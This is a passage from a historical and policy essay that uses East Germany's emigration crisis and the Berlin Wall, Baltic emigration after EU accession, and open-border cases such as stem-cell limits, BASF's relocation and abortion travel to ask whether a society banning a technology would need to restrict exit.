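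Khrushchev had approved the closure in early July. On 1 August he met the East German leader, Walter Ulbricht, to settle how and when to carry it out. The Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Notes on the Conversation of Comrade N.S. Khrushchev with Comrade W. Ulbricht* (1961) records more than two hours of talk, much of it about potatoes, steel and corn. Khrushchev noted that many engineers had fled and offered Soviet ones, saying, "They won't run away." He offered labourers too. Ulbricht said that his party had already decided to ask Bulgaria and Poland for workers, but he was slow to accept the engineers.

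Ulbricht described a wider economic problem. East Germans had 2 billion marks more to spend than the shops had goods to sell. To close the gap he had to freeze wages and raise some prices, which he said he could not do successfully with an open border. Another loss came from people who lived in East Berlin and worked in the West. The official count was 75,000, but Ulbricht thought the true number was higher. The state had also given up its main economic goal, to overtake West Germany in consumption per head and in productivity. He said engineers could see that the plan had shrunk and that nobody had explained it to them.

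Ulbricht had reason to stress the damage from the open border, since he was asking his allies for aid. Even so, he blamed much of the trouble on planners who had forgotten to allow for raw materials, Czechoslovakia's failure to deliver promised steel, and a bad harvest. Khrushchev suspected that the party had collectivised the farms too quickly. He also warned that the difficulties would not disappear once the border was closed.

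Khrushchev and Ulbricht agreed to keep the planned closure secret. Ulbricht wanted to explain the new economic policy first, but Khrushchev objected that any explanation would increase the exodus and fill the roads to Berlin with cars. He also told Ulbricht not to justify the closure on economic grounds, because that would mean admitting that East Germany could not compete. The two governments would present the closure as a defence of the socialist countries against the West. Twelve days later, early on a Sunday morning, police and soldiers sealed the border through the city.

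The transcript is good evidence that the leaders thought emigration was preventing them from carrying out their economic plans, but weaker evidence that the state had no alternative. The New Course had roughly halved departures in 1953, and neither man suggested trying it again. Ulbricht rejected retreating from collectivisation. He could not combine an open border with his particular programme, including collective farms, frozen wages and one-party rule.

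### Why leaving was so easy, and how much of it was economic

East Germans faced unusually few barriers to emigrating. West Germany treated them as citizens, with the same rights and welfare benefits as anyone born there, even if it did not recognise them as political refugees. They spoke the language, often had relatives in the West, and could get there for the price of a suburban train ticket. Western employers were also short of workers as the economy boomed. A nurse, for example, would probably face higher barriers when leaving a country that restrained a technology.

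No one can say exactly how many East Germans left for a better income. Contemporaries argued about it constantly, because West German officials wanted to tell "genuine" political refugees from the rest. Economic and political motives were hard to separate. A farmer who lost his land to a collective became poorer for a political reason, and shops were empty partly because the party put steelworks ahead of consumer goods.

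The gap in living standards between the two countries cannot have changed much between June and August 1953, yet monthly departures fell by almost two-thirds. Many of the people who left at the peak must therefore have done so because of what the government was doing, or because they feared what it would do next. The same seems true of the doctors. They were among the best-paid people in the country, although they could earn more in the West. One paediatrician who fled in 1960 wrote that he did not want to waste his working life, and left his furniture to his old clinic. Another doctor said that he disliked the West German system as well and would go to Ghana.

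However, people kept leaving even in 1959, the calmest year, when rationing had ended and consumer goods were improving. About 0.8% of the population left that year. This rate is probably the best guide to how many people would leave for a richer neighbour when their government is not actively driving them out, though it is too high because East Germany was still a dictatorship. If births and deaths balance, a country that loses 0.8% of its people every year loses a fifth of them in 28 years. A free society with an equally rich and welcoming neighbour might therefore face a serious loss, but it would have much longer to respond than the twelve years East Germany had.

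### Latvia and Lithuania after 1990

Latvia and Lithuania regained their independence from the Soviet Union in 1990 and 1991. They were far poorer than Western Europe when they joined the European Union in 2004. Britain, Ireland and Sweden opened their labour markets to them at once, and the other members did so gradually. A Lithuanian could then fly to Dublin on a cheap ticket and start work without a permit. This was slightly harder than taking the train across Berlin, because she needed some English and did not become an Irish citizen on arrival, but few other emigrants have had it easier.

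| | East Germany | Latvia | Lithuania |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | 1945–1961 | 1990–2025 | 1990–2025 |
| Population at the start | 18 million | 2.67 million | 3.69 million |
| Loss over the period | A fifth, by emigration alone | 30%, from all causes | 22%, from all causes |
| Emigration in a bad year | 1.8% (1953) | 1.9% (2010) | 1.8% (2011) |
| Income gap with richer neighbours | Widened | Narrowed | Narrowed |
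| Border | Closed in 1961 | Open | Open |

The losses in the table are not fully comparable. The Baltic figures include an excess of deaths over births. They also include Soviet soldiers and Russian-speaking civilians who left in the early 1990s. Many nationalists were glad to see them go, much as the SED had been glad to lose its landowners. The yearly rates are a fairer comparison. Lithuania recorded an even higher yearly rate in 2010, when 83,000 people, or 2.7% of the population, reported leaving. But many of them had left earlier and reported it only because the state had begun charging all registered residents for health insurance.

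These bad years followed the financial crisis, when Latvia's economy shrank by about a fifth and unemployment in both countries reached nearly 20%. The governments cut public wages and services, much as Ulbricht had wanted to hold down wages, but they kept their borders open. Emigration rose sharply, but it took people off the unemployment rolls, and many emigrants sent money home.

The 2016 IMF staff study *Emigration and Its Economic Impact on Eastern Europe* estimated that without emigration, total growth in the region's economies between 1995 and 2012 would have been about 7 percentage points higher on average, or around 0.4 points a year. The loss per person among those who stayed was smaller, because fewer people shared the output. Despite emigration, income per head in Lithuania and Latvia rose toward the EU average. Adjusted for prices, it was about half the average when they joined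 the EU. Twenty years later it was nearly 90% in Lithuania and about 70% in Latvia.

Lithuania's population stopped falling around 2019, at about 2.8 million. More people have since arrived than left, and the population had reached 2.89 million by the start of 2025. Many of the newcomers were Ukrainians and Belarusians, but about 20,000 Lithuanians also returned in a typical year. Latvia's population was still falling in 2025, at 1.86 million, although it too had taken in many Ukrainians. The difference is consistent with incomes, since Lithuania has grown richer than Latvia and draws more of its emigrants home. In East Germany, most people who returned in the 1950s faced police surveillance and suspicion, which is unlikely to have encouraged others to follow.

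Emigration had limited political effects in the Baltic states. In 2016 a Lithuanian party of farmers and greens went from one seat in parliament to 54 after a campaign in which emigration was a leading complaint. A new populist party came second in Latvia in 2018 and soon fell apart. Dancygier and colleagues found that departures helped the radical right in Sweden. The Baltic results loosely resemble that finding, but neither party owed its rise to emigration alone. Lithuania also created a parliamentary seat for citizens abroad in time for the 2020 election, which gave emigrants more say in the country they had left.

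Both countries had strong reasons not to restrict exit. Their constitutions protect the right to leave, and closing the border would have broken EU law and endangered the subsidies, trade and security that came with membership. They therefore did not keep their borders open purely on principle. But they had chosen those commitments themselves, and voters who had lived behind the Soviet border did not want to be shut in again.

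### Do heavy losses lead to a closed border?

Latvia and Lithuania show that a country can lose people for decades, in bad years as fast as East Germany did in 1953, and still keep its border open, its elections free and its economy growing. The argument for exit restrictions therefore has to rest on something besides the number of people leaving.

The most plausible explanation for the difference is whether the income gap with richer neighbours was narrowing. A young Latvian could expect wages at home to approach those in Ireland, because Latvian firms were free to adopt whatever Irish firms used. East Germans had been promised that they would overtake the West, and by 1961 they could see that they would not. A society that banned a technology might be in a similar position to East Germany if its neighbours kept gaining from that technology. In that respect, the Baltic record is reassuring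 only for a society that can keep up with its neighbours without the technology it has banned.

East Germany also differed from a society that bans one technology in how much its government refused to change. The SED defended one-party rule, collective farms, central planning and ideological control of schools, and each of these drove out a different group. When it relaxed some of these policies in 1953, the groups they affected largely stopped leaving. A society that has banned one technology can be flexible about nearly everything else. It can pay nurses more, leave universities alone, let people travel, and ask voters every few years whether they still want the ban.

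That flexibility would not help an engineer whose whole profession depended on the banned technology. Her position would be much like that of an East German farmer who wanted to keep his land. But such engineers are a small part of most populations. The ban would produce an exodus like East Germany's only if it lowered most people's living standards so far that wages, services and political freedom could no longer make up for it.

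## What the Berlin Wall achieved and what it cost

The Wall stopped the exodus almost at once. Nearly 700 East Germans a day had registered in the West between January and mid-August 1961. According to Michel and colleagues, the East German government let out about 25,000 people a year from 1962 to 1988, or roughly 70 a day, and legal emigrants outnumbered illegal ones by more than five to one. *Refugee Movement (1950–1963)*, from German History in Documents and Images, records that in the 1960s the government gave permission mainly to people of retirement age and that the yearly number soon fell below 20,000.

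Nothing else that happened in August 1961 can explain such a drop. The number of people the Wall kept in is less clear, because many of those who fled that summer were rushing to leave before the border closed. If departures would otherwise have returned to the 144,000 of 1959, the calmest year, the Wall held back about 120,000 people a year.

### Growth behind the Wall

The economic effects are harder to determine. Some changes were possible only because people could no longer leave. Within weeks the party was pressing workers to produce more for the same pay, which Ulbricht had felt unable to do while they could take a train to West Berlin. Conscription followed in January 1962. A year earlier it would probably have driven thousands of young men across the border. East Berliners who had worked in West Berlin now had to find jobs in the East.

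Other changes followed the Wall but had additional causes. By official figures, national income grew by less than 3% in both 1961 and 1962, and by around 5% a year in the second half of the decade. In between, the party began a reform that gave factory managers more freedom and rewarded them for profits. The leaders may have risked the reform only because people who disliked the results could not leave. But they had abandoned it by 1971, while the Wall still stood, and official growth had been faster in the late 1950s, when the border in Berlin was open.

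By a rough calculation, the Wall added about half a percentage point to East Germany's annual growth of 5%. The country had about 17 million people, so keeping 120,000 more of them at home each year added about 0.7% to the population. The estimate assumes, by a common rule of thumb, that output rises by two-thirds of a percent for each additional percent of workers. The contribution may have been somewhat larger, since emigrants were younger than average. The Wall added less to income per person, and perhaps nothing, because the extra output was divided among more people. It therefore did more for the size of the economy, and so for the power of the state, than for the typical household.

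As Khrushchev had predicted, East Germany's economic difficulties outlasted the open border. In late October 1989 the head of central planning, Gerhard Schürer, told the party leaders that productivity was 40% below the West German level, and most later estimates put the gap higher. He added that just keeping the foreign debt from growing would require cutting living standards by 25% to 30%.

### Deaths, prisoners and ransoms

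Historians have documented at least 140 deaths at the Berlin Wall, mostly of people trying to flee. Estimates for the whole border range from a few hundred deaths to more than 900, partly because researchers disagree about which accidents and guard deaths to include.

Far more people went to prison. East Germany held about 110,000 people for political crimes between 1960 and 1989, and Michel and colleagues cite estimates that between 40% and 75% of them, or about 44,000 to 82,000 people, faced charges that included trying to emigrate. *Economic Opportunities, Emigration and Exit Prisoners* (2020) uses the state's secret database of prisoners and finds that arrests for attempted flight rose as job prospects in West Germany improved. If a state closes its border to protect a technology ban and its neighbours keep getting richer, more people will try to cross, and the state will have to arrest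 more of them every decade or accept that more get through.

From 1963 East Germany also sold prisoners to West Germany, which had paid about 3.4 billion marks for some 33,000 of them by 1989, or around 100,000 marks each. Michel and colleagues cite an estimate by the sociologist Steven Pfaff that about 5% of successful emigrations involved a ransom. With 25,000 legal departures a year over 27 years, this comes to about 34,000 people, which is close to the recorded number. Erich Mielke, the head of the secret police, the Stasi, saw no point in feeding political prisoners who could leave. "I have to think economically for our country!" he told colleagues. The trade freed many people from prison, but it also let the state earn hard currency by imprisoning people for something it had itself made a crime.

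### Policing far from the border

A guard at the fence has a few minutes to stop someone who may have spent months getting ready. Police can catch people much more easily while they are still planning, but only if they know what those people are telling their friends. East German law therefore punished preparing to flee as well as fleeing. Officials also had to judge which citizens would come back from a trip abroad, and it helped if the traveller left a spouse and children behind. Guards might flee too, so commanders kept changing the pairs they sent out, and neither man could be sure the other would let him run.

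The Stasi grew from roughly 20,000 full-time staff in the early 1960s to 91,000 in 1989, not counting informants. The border troops numbered more than 40,000, and together the two made up about 1.5% of the workforce. Only some of the Stasi's work concerned emigration, but the figure gives an idea of how much labour a state may use to keep its workers from leaving.

Surveillance depended just as much on the closed border. Maddrell (2006), in *The Western secret services, the East German Ministry of State Security*, uses the Stasi's interrogation records to argue that the police state did not work properly before 1961, because people could escape it for a day or for good. Refugees in West Berlin told Western intelligence officers which of their former colleagues might be willing to spy. A courier took the colleague a letter inviting him to West Berlin, where he could meet his controller as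 often as once a fortnight. After August 1961, the spies who remained had to rely on radios, secret ink and hiding places for messages, which were all riskier than meeting in person.

The same records, together with British and American ones, show that Western governments offered jobs to East German scientists and engineers during the 1950s, especially those who had worked in the Soviet Union after the war. They wanted to weaken East German industry and limit the help it could give Moscow. The neighbours of a country that restrains a technology might also recruit its specialists.

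### Letting some people go

East Germany let some people leave more readily than others. Pensioners drew benefits and did little work, so the state gained when West Germany took over their support. In a sample of East Berlin applications to leave from the 1980s, Michel and colleagues found that people over 60 had about a 60% chance of approval the first time they applied, compared with about 25% for everyone else. Professionals had less than half the chance of approval that unemployed people had. Officials refused medical staff, saying that losing a doctor or nurse "infringes in major ways on the quality of life of sick citizens". A society that restrains technology could give the same reason if it were short of nurses.

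The state was also glad to lose its critics. In 1976 it refused to let the singer Wolf Biermann back in after a concert in West Germany, and the interior minister privately endorsed letting hostile citizens leave if they kept asking to go. To deter people from making trouble just to get a visa, the state made applicants suffer before they could leave. It put many under surveillance, and employers demoted or dismissed them. Nearly 59% of first-time applicants in the sample faced surveillance or prison for applying. Active opposition raised an applicant's chance of approval by about 12 percentage points, and the chance of punishment by even more.

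The largest attempt to keep control by letting people leave began in East Germany in 1983. Its leaders hoped to get rid of their troublemakers all at once. The country was close to bankruptcy after Western banks stopped lending. West Germany arranged two loans of a billion marks each and asked for easier travel and emigration in return. The Soviet Union, which wanted a disarmament agreement, also pressed East Germany to loosen its restrictions. New applications to leave rose from about 10,300 a year to 57,600 in 1984, when 74,000 people left.

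At first this seemed to work. *A Little Lift in the Iron Curtain* compares counties that lost an above-average share of their people in 1984 with those that lost less. A year later, illegal attempts to cross the border had fallen by about 15% in the high-emigration counties relative to the others, and other political crimes had fallen by about 13%. From 1987 the attempts rose steeply. Over the whole period after the reform, they increased by more than 200%, and petitions about exit visas increased by about half. Stricter policing probably doesn't explain the rise in attempts, because successful escapes rose too. Ordinary crime fell and stayed lower, but this effect disappears after adjusting for population, so it may only reflect the smaller number of people left.

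### The summer and autumn of 1989

In 1989 East Germany lost control of who left. East Germans could take holidays in allied countries, so the Wall worked only as long as those countries guarded their own western borders. In May Hungary began to dismantle the fence on its border with Austria. The table shows departures alongside protests. It draws mainly on the chronology in Bleiker's *Nonviolent Struggle and the Revolution in East Germany* (1993). The Leipzig figure for November is from Lohmann, who counts thirteen successive Monday demonstrations there from 25 September.

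| 1989 | Leaving | Protest |
|---|---|---|
| May | Hungary starts to remove its border fence | Boycotts and protests over rigged local elections |
| August | 661 people flee to Austria during a "Pan-European Picnic" on the border | New opposition groups are forming |
| 11 September | Hungary opens the border, and 15,000 East Germans reach the West within three days | |
| 2 October | Refugees from West German embassies travel west by special train | 25,000 march in Leipzig, and police disperse them violently |
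| 9 October | Thousands leave every day | 70,000 in Leipzig |
| 16 October | | 120,000 in Leipzig |
| 4–6 November | About 10,000 leave every day | Over 500,000 in East Berlin, over 300,000 in Leipzig |
| 9 November | The Wall opens | |

The government had insisted that the trains from the embassies cross East German territory, and people who heard about them tried to climb aboard. In early October the government also stopped visa-free travel to Czechoslovakia, the last country that most East Germans could enter without a permit. People who still hoped to leave were now stuck at home and angry, and the next demonstration in Leipzig was almost three times as large as the one before.

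Erich Honecker, who had led the country since 1971, said at first that he would not shed a tear for those who left. By 12 October the leadership was saying on the front page of the party newspaper that "socialism needs everybody". Hospitals, factories and public transport were short of staff, and soldiers filled in where they could. Bleiker cites an estimate that every 10,000 emigrants cost the economy ten billion marks. That is a million marks per emigrant, which seems far too high.

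Honecker lost power on 18 October. On 9 November his successors tried to regain control with a rule that let people travel if they first applied for a passport. But their spokesman announced that everyone could leave immediately, and crowds walked to the crossings. At one crossing, where thousands had gathered, officials tried the old policy of exporting troublemakers one last time. Michel and colleagues report that superiors told the commander to let the most aggressive people through and stamp their papers so that they could not return.

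### Hirschman's revision

Hirschman argued in his 1970 book that easy exit weakens voice, an idea that Hoffmann (2004) describes as a see-saw in *Exit, Voice, and the Lessons from the Cuban Case*. By this logic, the escape route through Hungary should have calmed East Germany, which fits Honecker's lack of tears for those who left. The idea also implies that closing the border should have made protest more common. Yet in the 28 years after 1961, East Germany, which suppressed voice as well as exit, saw nothing like the uprising of 1953, which had happened while the border in Berlin was open.

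In *Exit, Voice, and the Fate of the German Democratic Republic*, Hirschman (1993) accepted that his model had missed something and concluded that exit and voice had worked in 1989 as a "tandem" and as "confederates". The flight through Hungary encouraged protest in several ways. It showed that the state could no longer enforce its most important prohibition, so people who had kept quiet for years began to wonder what else it could not enforce. Those who wanted to leave but could not get out took to the streets, chanting "We want out". The departures also upset people who had no wish to go but had lost friends and colleagues, and they answered with the chant "We're staying here".

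Activists in Leipzig told Hirschman that the second chant could mean "we're staying although we don't like it" or "you won't get rid of us". The second meaning was alarming for a government that had spent years getting rid of its critics. Many reformers thought that the emigrants were deserting them, and at one Leipzig demonstration in September the two groups marched separately.

The departures of 1984 had not set off anything similar. A Protestant bishop quoted by Hirschman said that people had then left "secretly, softly and silently". Families that had waited years for a permit had every reason not to endanger it by holding a farewell party. In 1989 thousands of people camped in embassy gardens in front of television cameras, which turned the private decision to leave into a public event that everyone could interpret. Mueller's *Escape from the GDR, 1961-1989* goes further and treats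 collective escape as a form of protest, often the only one available to ordinary people under such a regime.

Hirschman found that exit can either undermine voice or encourage it. Hoffmann compares East Germany with Cuba, whose government also let its opponents leave but survived the crisis after 1989. He argues that the effect of exit depends less on the number of emigrants than on whether the government controls the terms on which they leave. The Cuban government kept that control, while the East German government lost it.

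### When departures feed protest and when they drain it

In a 2003 statistical study, Steven Pfaff and Hyojoung Kim compared emigration and protest across East German counties during the revolution. They expected departures to have two opposite effects. People who see others leave learn how widespread discontent is, which encourages protest, but each departure also removes someone who might have marched or persuaded friends to come along. Pfaff and Kim therefore tested whether protest rose with emigration up to a point and then fell. They found this pattern, and protest was greatest where emigration was substantial but not extreme.

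A simple formula with this shape is

*P* = 10*E* − 2*E*²,

where *E* is the percentage of residents who have left, *P* is the amount of protest and the numbers are invented. Protest is 8 when 1% have gone, peaks at 12.5 when 2.5% have gone, and is back to 8 at 4%. The first term stands for the signal that departures send and the second for the people they take away.

*Exit-Voice Dynamics and the Collapse of East Germany* (Pfaff, 2006) developed the argument at book length. The blogger Holy-Disorder (2009), in *The 'voice' of protest and the 'exit' of emigration*, summarizes Pfaff as arguing that exit stimulates protest up to a point, then weakens it by removing activists and other key people. Pfaff also thought that blocking both exit and voice gives rulers a false sense of security, since nothing warns them that they are failing.

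The curve is plausible, but inferring a threshold for another country from it would be rash. The same grievances make people leave and protest, so high levels of both in a county do not prove that one caused the other. The timing of departures also matters. Research on the earlier emigration, including a 2021 version of *A Little Lift in the Iron Curtain*, finds that places that lost more people in the 1980s had less protest in 1989, although new demand to leave offset part of the effect. Those emigrants had been gone for years, and opposition groups had lost the friendships they depended on. The people who fled in September 1989 had only just left, so their absence was newly visible at work and school.

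Besides emigration, political imprisonment and contact with the West distinguished rebellious counties from quiet ones. *Political Imprisonment and Protest Mobilization* (Steinert and Dworschak, 2022) found that counties with more political imprisonment protested earlier, so the penalties that protected the border may have helped to bring it down. A 1972 agreement made it easier for West Germans to visit some districts than others. Stegmann (2018) compared places on either side of the dividing lines and found that those with easier access received more visitors and protested more in 1989. A state that wants to maintain a closed border may therefore also have to keep visitors out.

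### Whether the Wall made the state last

East Germany lasted 28 years behind the Wall, and its government opened the Wall 59 days after Hungary let East Germans through. The first half of this history supports fairly well the view that only the closed border kept the state going. Before 1961, the country was losing workers faster than its planners could replace them. Afterwards it lost few people, most of whom the state chose to let go. With an open border, Ulbricht's programme would probably have failed within a few years, though a milder one might have survived.

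The events of 1989 are weaker evidence, because exit was not the only thing that changed that year. Soviet troops had crushed the East German uprising of 1953, and everyone knew they might do so again until Mikhail Gorbachev withdrew Soviet military backing for the regime in the late 1980s. The communist parties of Poland, Hungary and Czechoslovakia lost their monopoly on power at about the same time, without a comparable rush for the border. East Germany's rulers would probably have lost their monopoly too, even if Hungary had kept its border fence. The exodus sped up their fall, and it may have determined whether East Germany survived as a state.

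Unlike Poland, which could give up communism and remain a country, East Germany had little reason to exist apart from socialism, and it lay next to a larger, richer German state that offered every East German citizenship. It joined that state on 3 October 1990. Hirschman saw East Germany's disappearance as the penalty for having suppressed exit and voice for so long. But perhaps no reform could have saved it, in which case its leaders were right that they could not open the border and keep the country. Most societies that might ban a technology are not in this position, because they could repeal the ban if it failed and still survive.

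They would still face the Wall's other weakness, which is that it protected bad policies along with the state. In 1953 a surge in departures forced the party to make concessions to farmers within months. After 1961 the leaders had to learn what people thought from informants and from up to a million petitions a year, and they could ignore both. A government that closed its border to defend a technology ban would also lose the warning that departures provide. It might not find out that the ban had become intolerable, or that people wanted to leave over something else that it could easily have fixed.

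A state that restrained technology by limiting exit would also depend on other countries' borders. East Germany fortified its own frontier for decades, then lost citizens who had gone on holiday to Hungary and left from there. To prevent this, a restraining state would have to keep its citizens at home or let them visit only countries that would stop them from travelling on.

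## Technology bans in countries people are free to leave

East Germany closed its border to defend a whole economic and political system. Democracies have more often banned or limited one technique while other countries allowed it, and let people who wanted it go elsewhere. These cases are closer to technological restraint, but a country without embryonic stem-cell research or genetically modified crops is hardly poorer than its neighbours. They therefore cannot show what would happen at an open border if a ban held down most people's incomes. They are better evidence about the specialists, firms and patients whom a ban affects most.

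| Ban or limit | Who went elsewhere | Did the state try to stop them? | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| US limits on federal money for embryonic stem-cell research | A few researchers | No | 2001–2009 |
| German limits on embryonic stem cells | Unknown number of researchers | No, but some risked prosecution for work abroad | Since 1991, loosened in 2008 |
| European limits on genetically modified crops | BASF's plant biotechnology headquarters | No | Largely still in force |
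| Ireland's constitutional ban on abortion | About 170,000 women, for treatment | Yes, in 1992 | 1983–2018 |
| Abortion bans in US states | Over 100,000 people a year, for treatment | Some states punish people who help | Since 2022 |

### Stem-cell scientists in the United States

Embryonic stem cells can develop into any type of cell in the body, and researchers hope to use them to repair damaged tissue. Obtaining them usually means destroying a human embryo a few days old. On 9 August 2001 President George W. Bush limited federal funding for this research to cell lines, or self-renewing cultures, that laboratories had already created. Work paid for by companies, charities or individual states stayed legal. But the National Institutes of Health (NIH), a federal agency, funds most basic biomedical research at American universities, and many people therefore expected scientists to leave the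 country.

One prominent scientist, Roger Pedersen, moved from California to Britain that summer. He had decided to go before Bush's announcement and blamed political uncertainty. *Policy Considerations for States Supporting Stem Cell Research* (Levine, 2006) reports a survey on whether others might follow. Levine sent it to 1,033 American stem-cell scientists in autumn 2005, and 365 gave usable replies. A few months later he put similar questions to 3,751 biomedical scientists in less contentious fields, and 1,029 did so. Among heads of laboratories, 34% of the stem-cell scientists thought they were likely to leave their institution within three or four years, compared with 21% of the others.

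Scientists can leave an institution without leaving the country. Levine covered job offers in a companion article, *Research policy and the mobility of US stem cell scientists* (2006), which California Stem Cell Report's *Hard Data* (2006) quotes at length. Over the previous year, heads of stem-cell laboratories had been 1.6 times as likely as their counterparts to receive any job offer and 5.3 times as likely to receive one from abroad. About 12% had both a foreign and a domestic offer.

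These figures measure how much other institutions wanted the scientists, and the field was new and fashionable enough to attract recruiters whatever Bush had done. More of the stem-cell scientists were also born abroad (35% of laboratory heads, against 20% of the comparison group), which may have given them more foreign contacts. Scientists who were thinking of moving may also have been more likely to answer the survey. Levine tried to isolate the effect of policy by comparing states. For stem-cell scientists, working in a state with restrictive laws was associated with an extra 1.1 points on a ten-point scale of likelihood to leave, after accounting for whatever made all scientists in that state more likely to leave. But when he asked laboratory heads for the most important factor in a move, 37% chose the strength of the network of collaborators and only 15% chose state funding for stem-cell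 research.

Few embryonic stem-cell researchers seem to have emigrated. Addresses on scientific papers show that the share of relocating researchers who went abroad jumped in 2003, but the numbers are too small to rule out chance, and the share soon fell. By then researchers had an alternative in California, where voters in November 2004 had approved $3 billion for stem-cell research over ten years. Of the researchers in the field who changed cities, about 5% went to California in 2003 and 12% in 2006. Even before most of the money arrived, 34% of the job offers that stem-cell scientists reported to Levine came from California, compared with 11% in other fields.

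Permissive laws attract some scientists more than others. *Science policy and the geographic preferences of stem cell scientists* finds that such laws help predict which countries stem cell scientists prefer, but that China appealed mainly to American scientists of Chinese origin.

Research can also move abroad while the researcher stays at home. *Growing Stem Cells* (Furman, Murray and Stern, 2012) counts the later papers, from the United States and elsewhere, that cited the founding papers on human embryonic stem cells. To estimate what would have happened without Bush's policy, it does the same for RNA interference, a way of switching genes off that biologists had discovered at about the same time and that the policy did not affect. If, to use invented numbers, American papers building on RNA interference doubled after 2001 while those building on stem cells grew by 30%, American stem-cell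 output would be 1.3/2, or 65%, of the expected level, a shortfall of 35%.

The estimated shortfall in American research was 35% to 40%, most of it between 2001 and 2003. Research recovered from 2004 to 2007. Scientists at elite universities found other funding, and the shortfall was smaller for papers written with foreign partners than for purely American ones. Scientists without rich donors or foreign partners were therefore hurt more, although all the scientists were equally free to leave.

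The limit ended through politics. Congress voted to relax it in 2006, but Bush vetoed the bill, and his successor, Barack Obama, lifted the limit in March 2009. The dispute returned on 23 January 2026, when NIH paused approval of new embryonic cell lines for federally funded research while it considered whether other methods could replace them. In April, a federation of biological societies asked for an end to the pause (Randolph 2026, *FASEB Comments on NIH RFI on hESC Utility*). Scientists have less reason to emigrate over such restrictions than in 2001, because they can now reprogram adult cells to behave much like embryonic ones. A good substitute for a banned technology may do more to keep specialists at home than higher pay.

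### German scientists and work abroad

Germany went further than withholding money and made it a crime to produce embryonic stem cells, under the Embryo Protection Act, in force since 1991. That act did not cover importing cells that foreigners had produced. In 2000 the researcher Oliver Brüstle applied for public funding for a project that needed imported cells, and after a long debate parliament passed the Stem Cell Act of 2002. The new act banned imports, but scientists could get permission for important research that they could do in no other way, provided that the cell line dated from before 1 January 2002. Taupitz explains in *The German Stem Cell Act* that parliament chose a past date so that German demand could not lead anyone abroad to destroy an embryo.

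According to Stafford's *Stem cell collaboration illegal*, leaving Germany might be the only legal option for a scientist who wanted to create new stem cell lines. Even leaving was not safe for everyone, because German criminal law covers some acts that public officials commit abroad and can treat university staff as officials. The Scientist's *DFG seeks to clarify stem cell rules* describes a legal opinion that advised professors to be careful when working abroad.

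Scientists who stayed in Germany and worked closely with foreign colleagues could face up to three years in prison for the colleagues' research on newer cell lines, even though it was legal where the colleagues did it. Lawyers disagreed about whether courts would convict them, but the uncertainty alone made foreign groups hesitate to include Germans in joint projects. In 2006 the German Research Foundation, the country's main public funder of research, said it knew of scientists who had avoided the field or given it up. These scientists escaped the restrictions without having to emigrate, and the country kept their taxes and most of their skills.

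In April 2008 parliament voted by 346 to 228 to move the cut-off date to 1 May 2007 and to limit the Act to cells located in Germany. Under the official text, Bundesministerium der Justiz's *Stammzellgesetz* (2002), anyone who imports or uses such cells without permission still faces up to three years in prison. Parliament did not change the Embryo Protection Act. According to Taupitz, a researcher in Germany who helps derive new cells abroad commits a crime even if the other country allows it.

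Germany made the ban at home easier to live with by loosening its restrictions on work abroad, and the ban has lasted. The Deutsche Forschungsgemeinschaft, a research foundation, was still lobbying for change in July 2026. Its entry in the parliamentary lobby register, *Modernisierung der Regelungen für embryonale Stammzellforschung* (2026), describes the German rules as stricter than those of almost any other European country and the permitted cell lines as often outdated.

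Critics accused Germany of double standards for using cells that it forbade its own scientists to make. Taupitz replies that using a product differs from producing it, and points out that German fertility treatment also relies on embryo research done in other countries. The compromise lets German patients benefit from foreign discoveries, but it leaves German scientists dependent on old materials and foreign patents.

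### BASF moves to North Carolina

Europe restricted genetically modified crops without banning them outright. Firms could apply for approval to sell them, but few crops got through, and several governments stopped their farmers from planting an approved maize. On 16 January 2012 the chemical company BASF announced that it would move the headquarters of its plant biotechnology business from Limburgerhof, Germany, to Raleigh, North Carolina. It also stopped developing crops meant only for Europe. The company blamed a "lack of acceptance" among consumers and farmers, according to Alberta Farmer Express' *BASF to focus plant biotech work on Americas* (2012). ISAAA's *BASF European Operations to Move to U.S* (2012) reports that the head of the business, Peter Eckes, also cited European regulation but said BASF was not leaving Europe completely.

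eFeedLink (2012) gives the job numbers. The workforce at Limburgerhof fell from 157 to 11, and BASF cut another 63 jobs when it closed sites in eastern Germany and Sweden. That makes 209 lost jobs, yet the company put the reduction for Europe at 140. The remaining 69 or so presumably moved to other European sites. BASF's own release, copied by the campaign site GMWatch (2012), names Ghent and Berlin as places where it would strengthen research.

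The move was easy because BASF had had plant scientists at Research Triangle Park, near Raleigh, since 1998. BASF (2012) reported a workforce of about 780 at the site and announced a $33 million investment there. A large firm can shift its next investment from one of its sites to another without needing a visa. BASF was also following its customers, since farmers in the Americas were free to plant the crops it developed. Research for those customers could continue in Belgium and Germany.

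Neither Germany nor the European Union tried to stop BASF from leaving. The restrictions stayed in place after it left, and in 2015 the EU made it easier for member states to ban the cultivation of genetically modified crops. More than half of them soon did. European farmers continued to feed their animals imported genetically modified soya. In December 2025, almost fourteen years after BASF's announcement, EU negotiators agreed to loosen the rules for many plants made with newer gene-editing methods. Losing a headquarters and 140 jobs may have strengthened the case for reform, but it did not make the restrictions unsustainable.

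### The girl whom an Irish court forbade to travel

Patients who travel abroad for a banned treatment usually come home within days, so the state loses almost no tax revenue or skills when they leave. Ireland nevertheless tried to stop one such patient from travelling.

In 1983 two-thirds of Irish voters approved a constitutional amendment that gave "the unborn" a right to life equal to the mother's. Abortion was legal in England, a short flight away, and thousands of Irish women went there for abortions every year. In February 1992 a 14-year-old girl, known in court as X, travelled to England with her parents for an abortion after a man the family knew had raped her. Her parents had asked the Irish police whether tissue from the fetus could serve as evidence against him. The attorney general learned of the question and obtained a court order, and the family came home. On 17 February the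 High Court forbade the girl to leave Ireland for nine months.

The order was an exit restriction that a democracy imposed on one child, and it caused large protests. The Supreme Court lifted it nine days later. The judges accepted that the girl might kill herself, so her life was at risk and she could lawfully have an abortion even in Ireland. But three of the five thought that a court could stop a pregnant woman from travelling if her life was not in danger.

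In November 1992, Irish voters approved an amendment protecting the freedom to travel to another country, by 62% to 38%, and another protecting access to information about services there, by 60% to 40%. The abortion ban remained for 26 more years. According to British health statistics, about 170,000 women with Irish addresses had abortions in England and Wales between 1980 and 2016. The yearly number peaked at almost 6,700 in 2001 and had roughly halved by 2016, partly because women had begun to order abortion pills online.

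In May 2018, 66% of voters chose to repeal the 1983 amendment, nearly the same share that had approved it. Parliament then legalised abortion, and services began in January 2019.

### American states and the people who help

In June 2022, the US Supreme Court allowed states to ban abortion, and more than a dozen soon did. The Guttmacher Institute, a research group that supports abortion rights, estimates that about 155,000 people crossed a state line for an abortion in 2024. Lawmakers who wanted to limit this travel have mostly targeted people who help patients rather than adult patients themselves.

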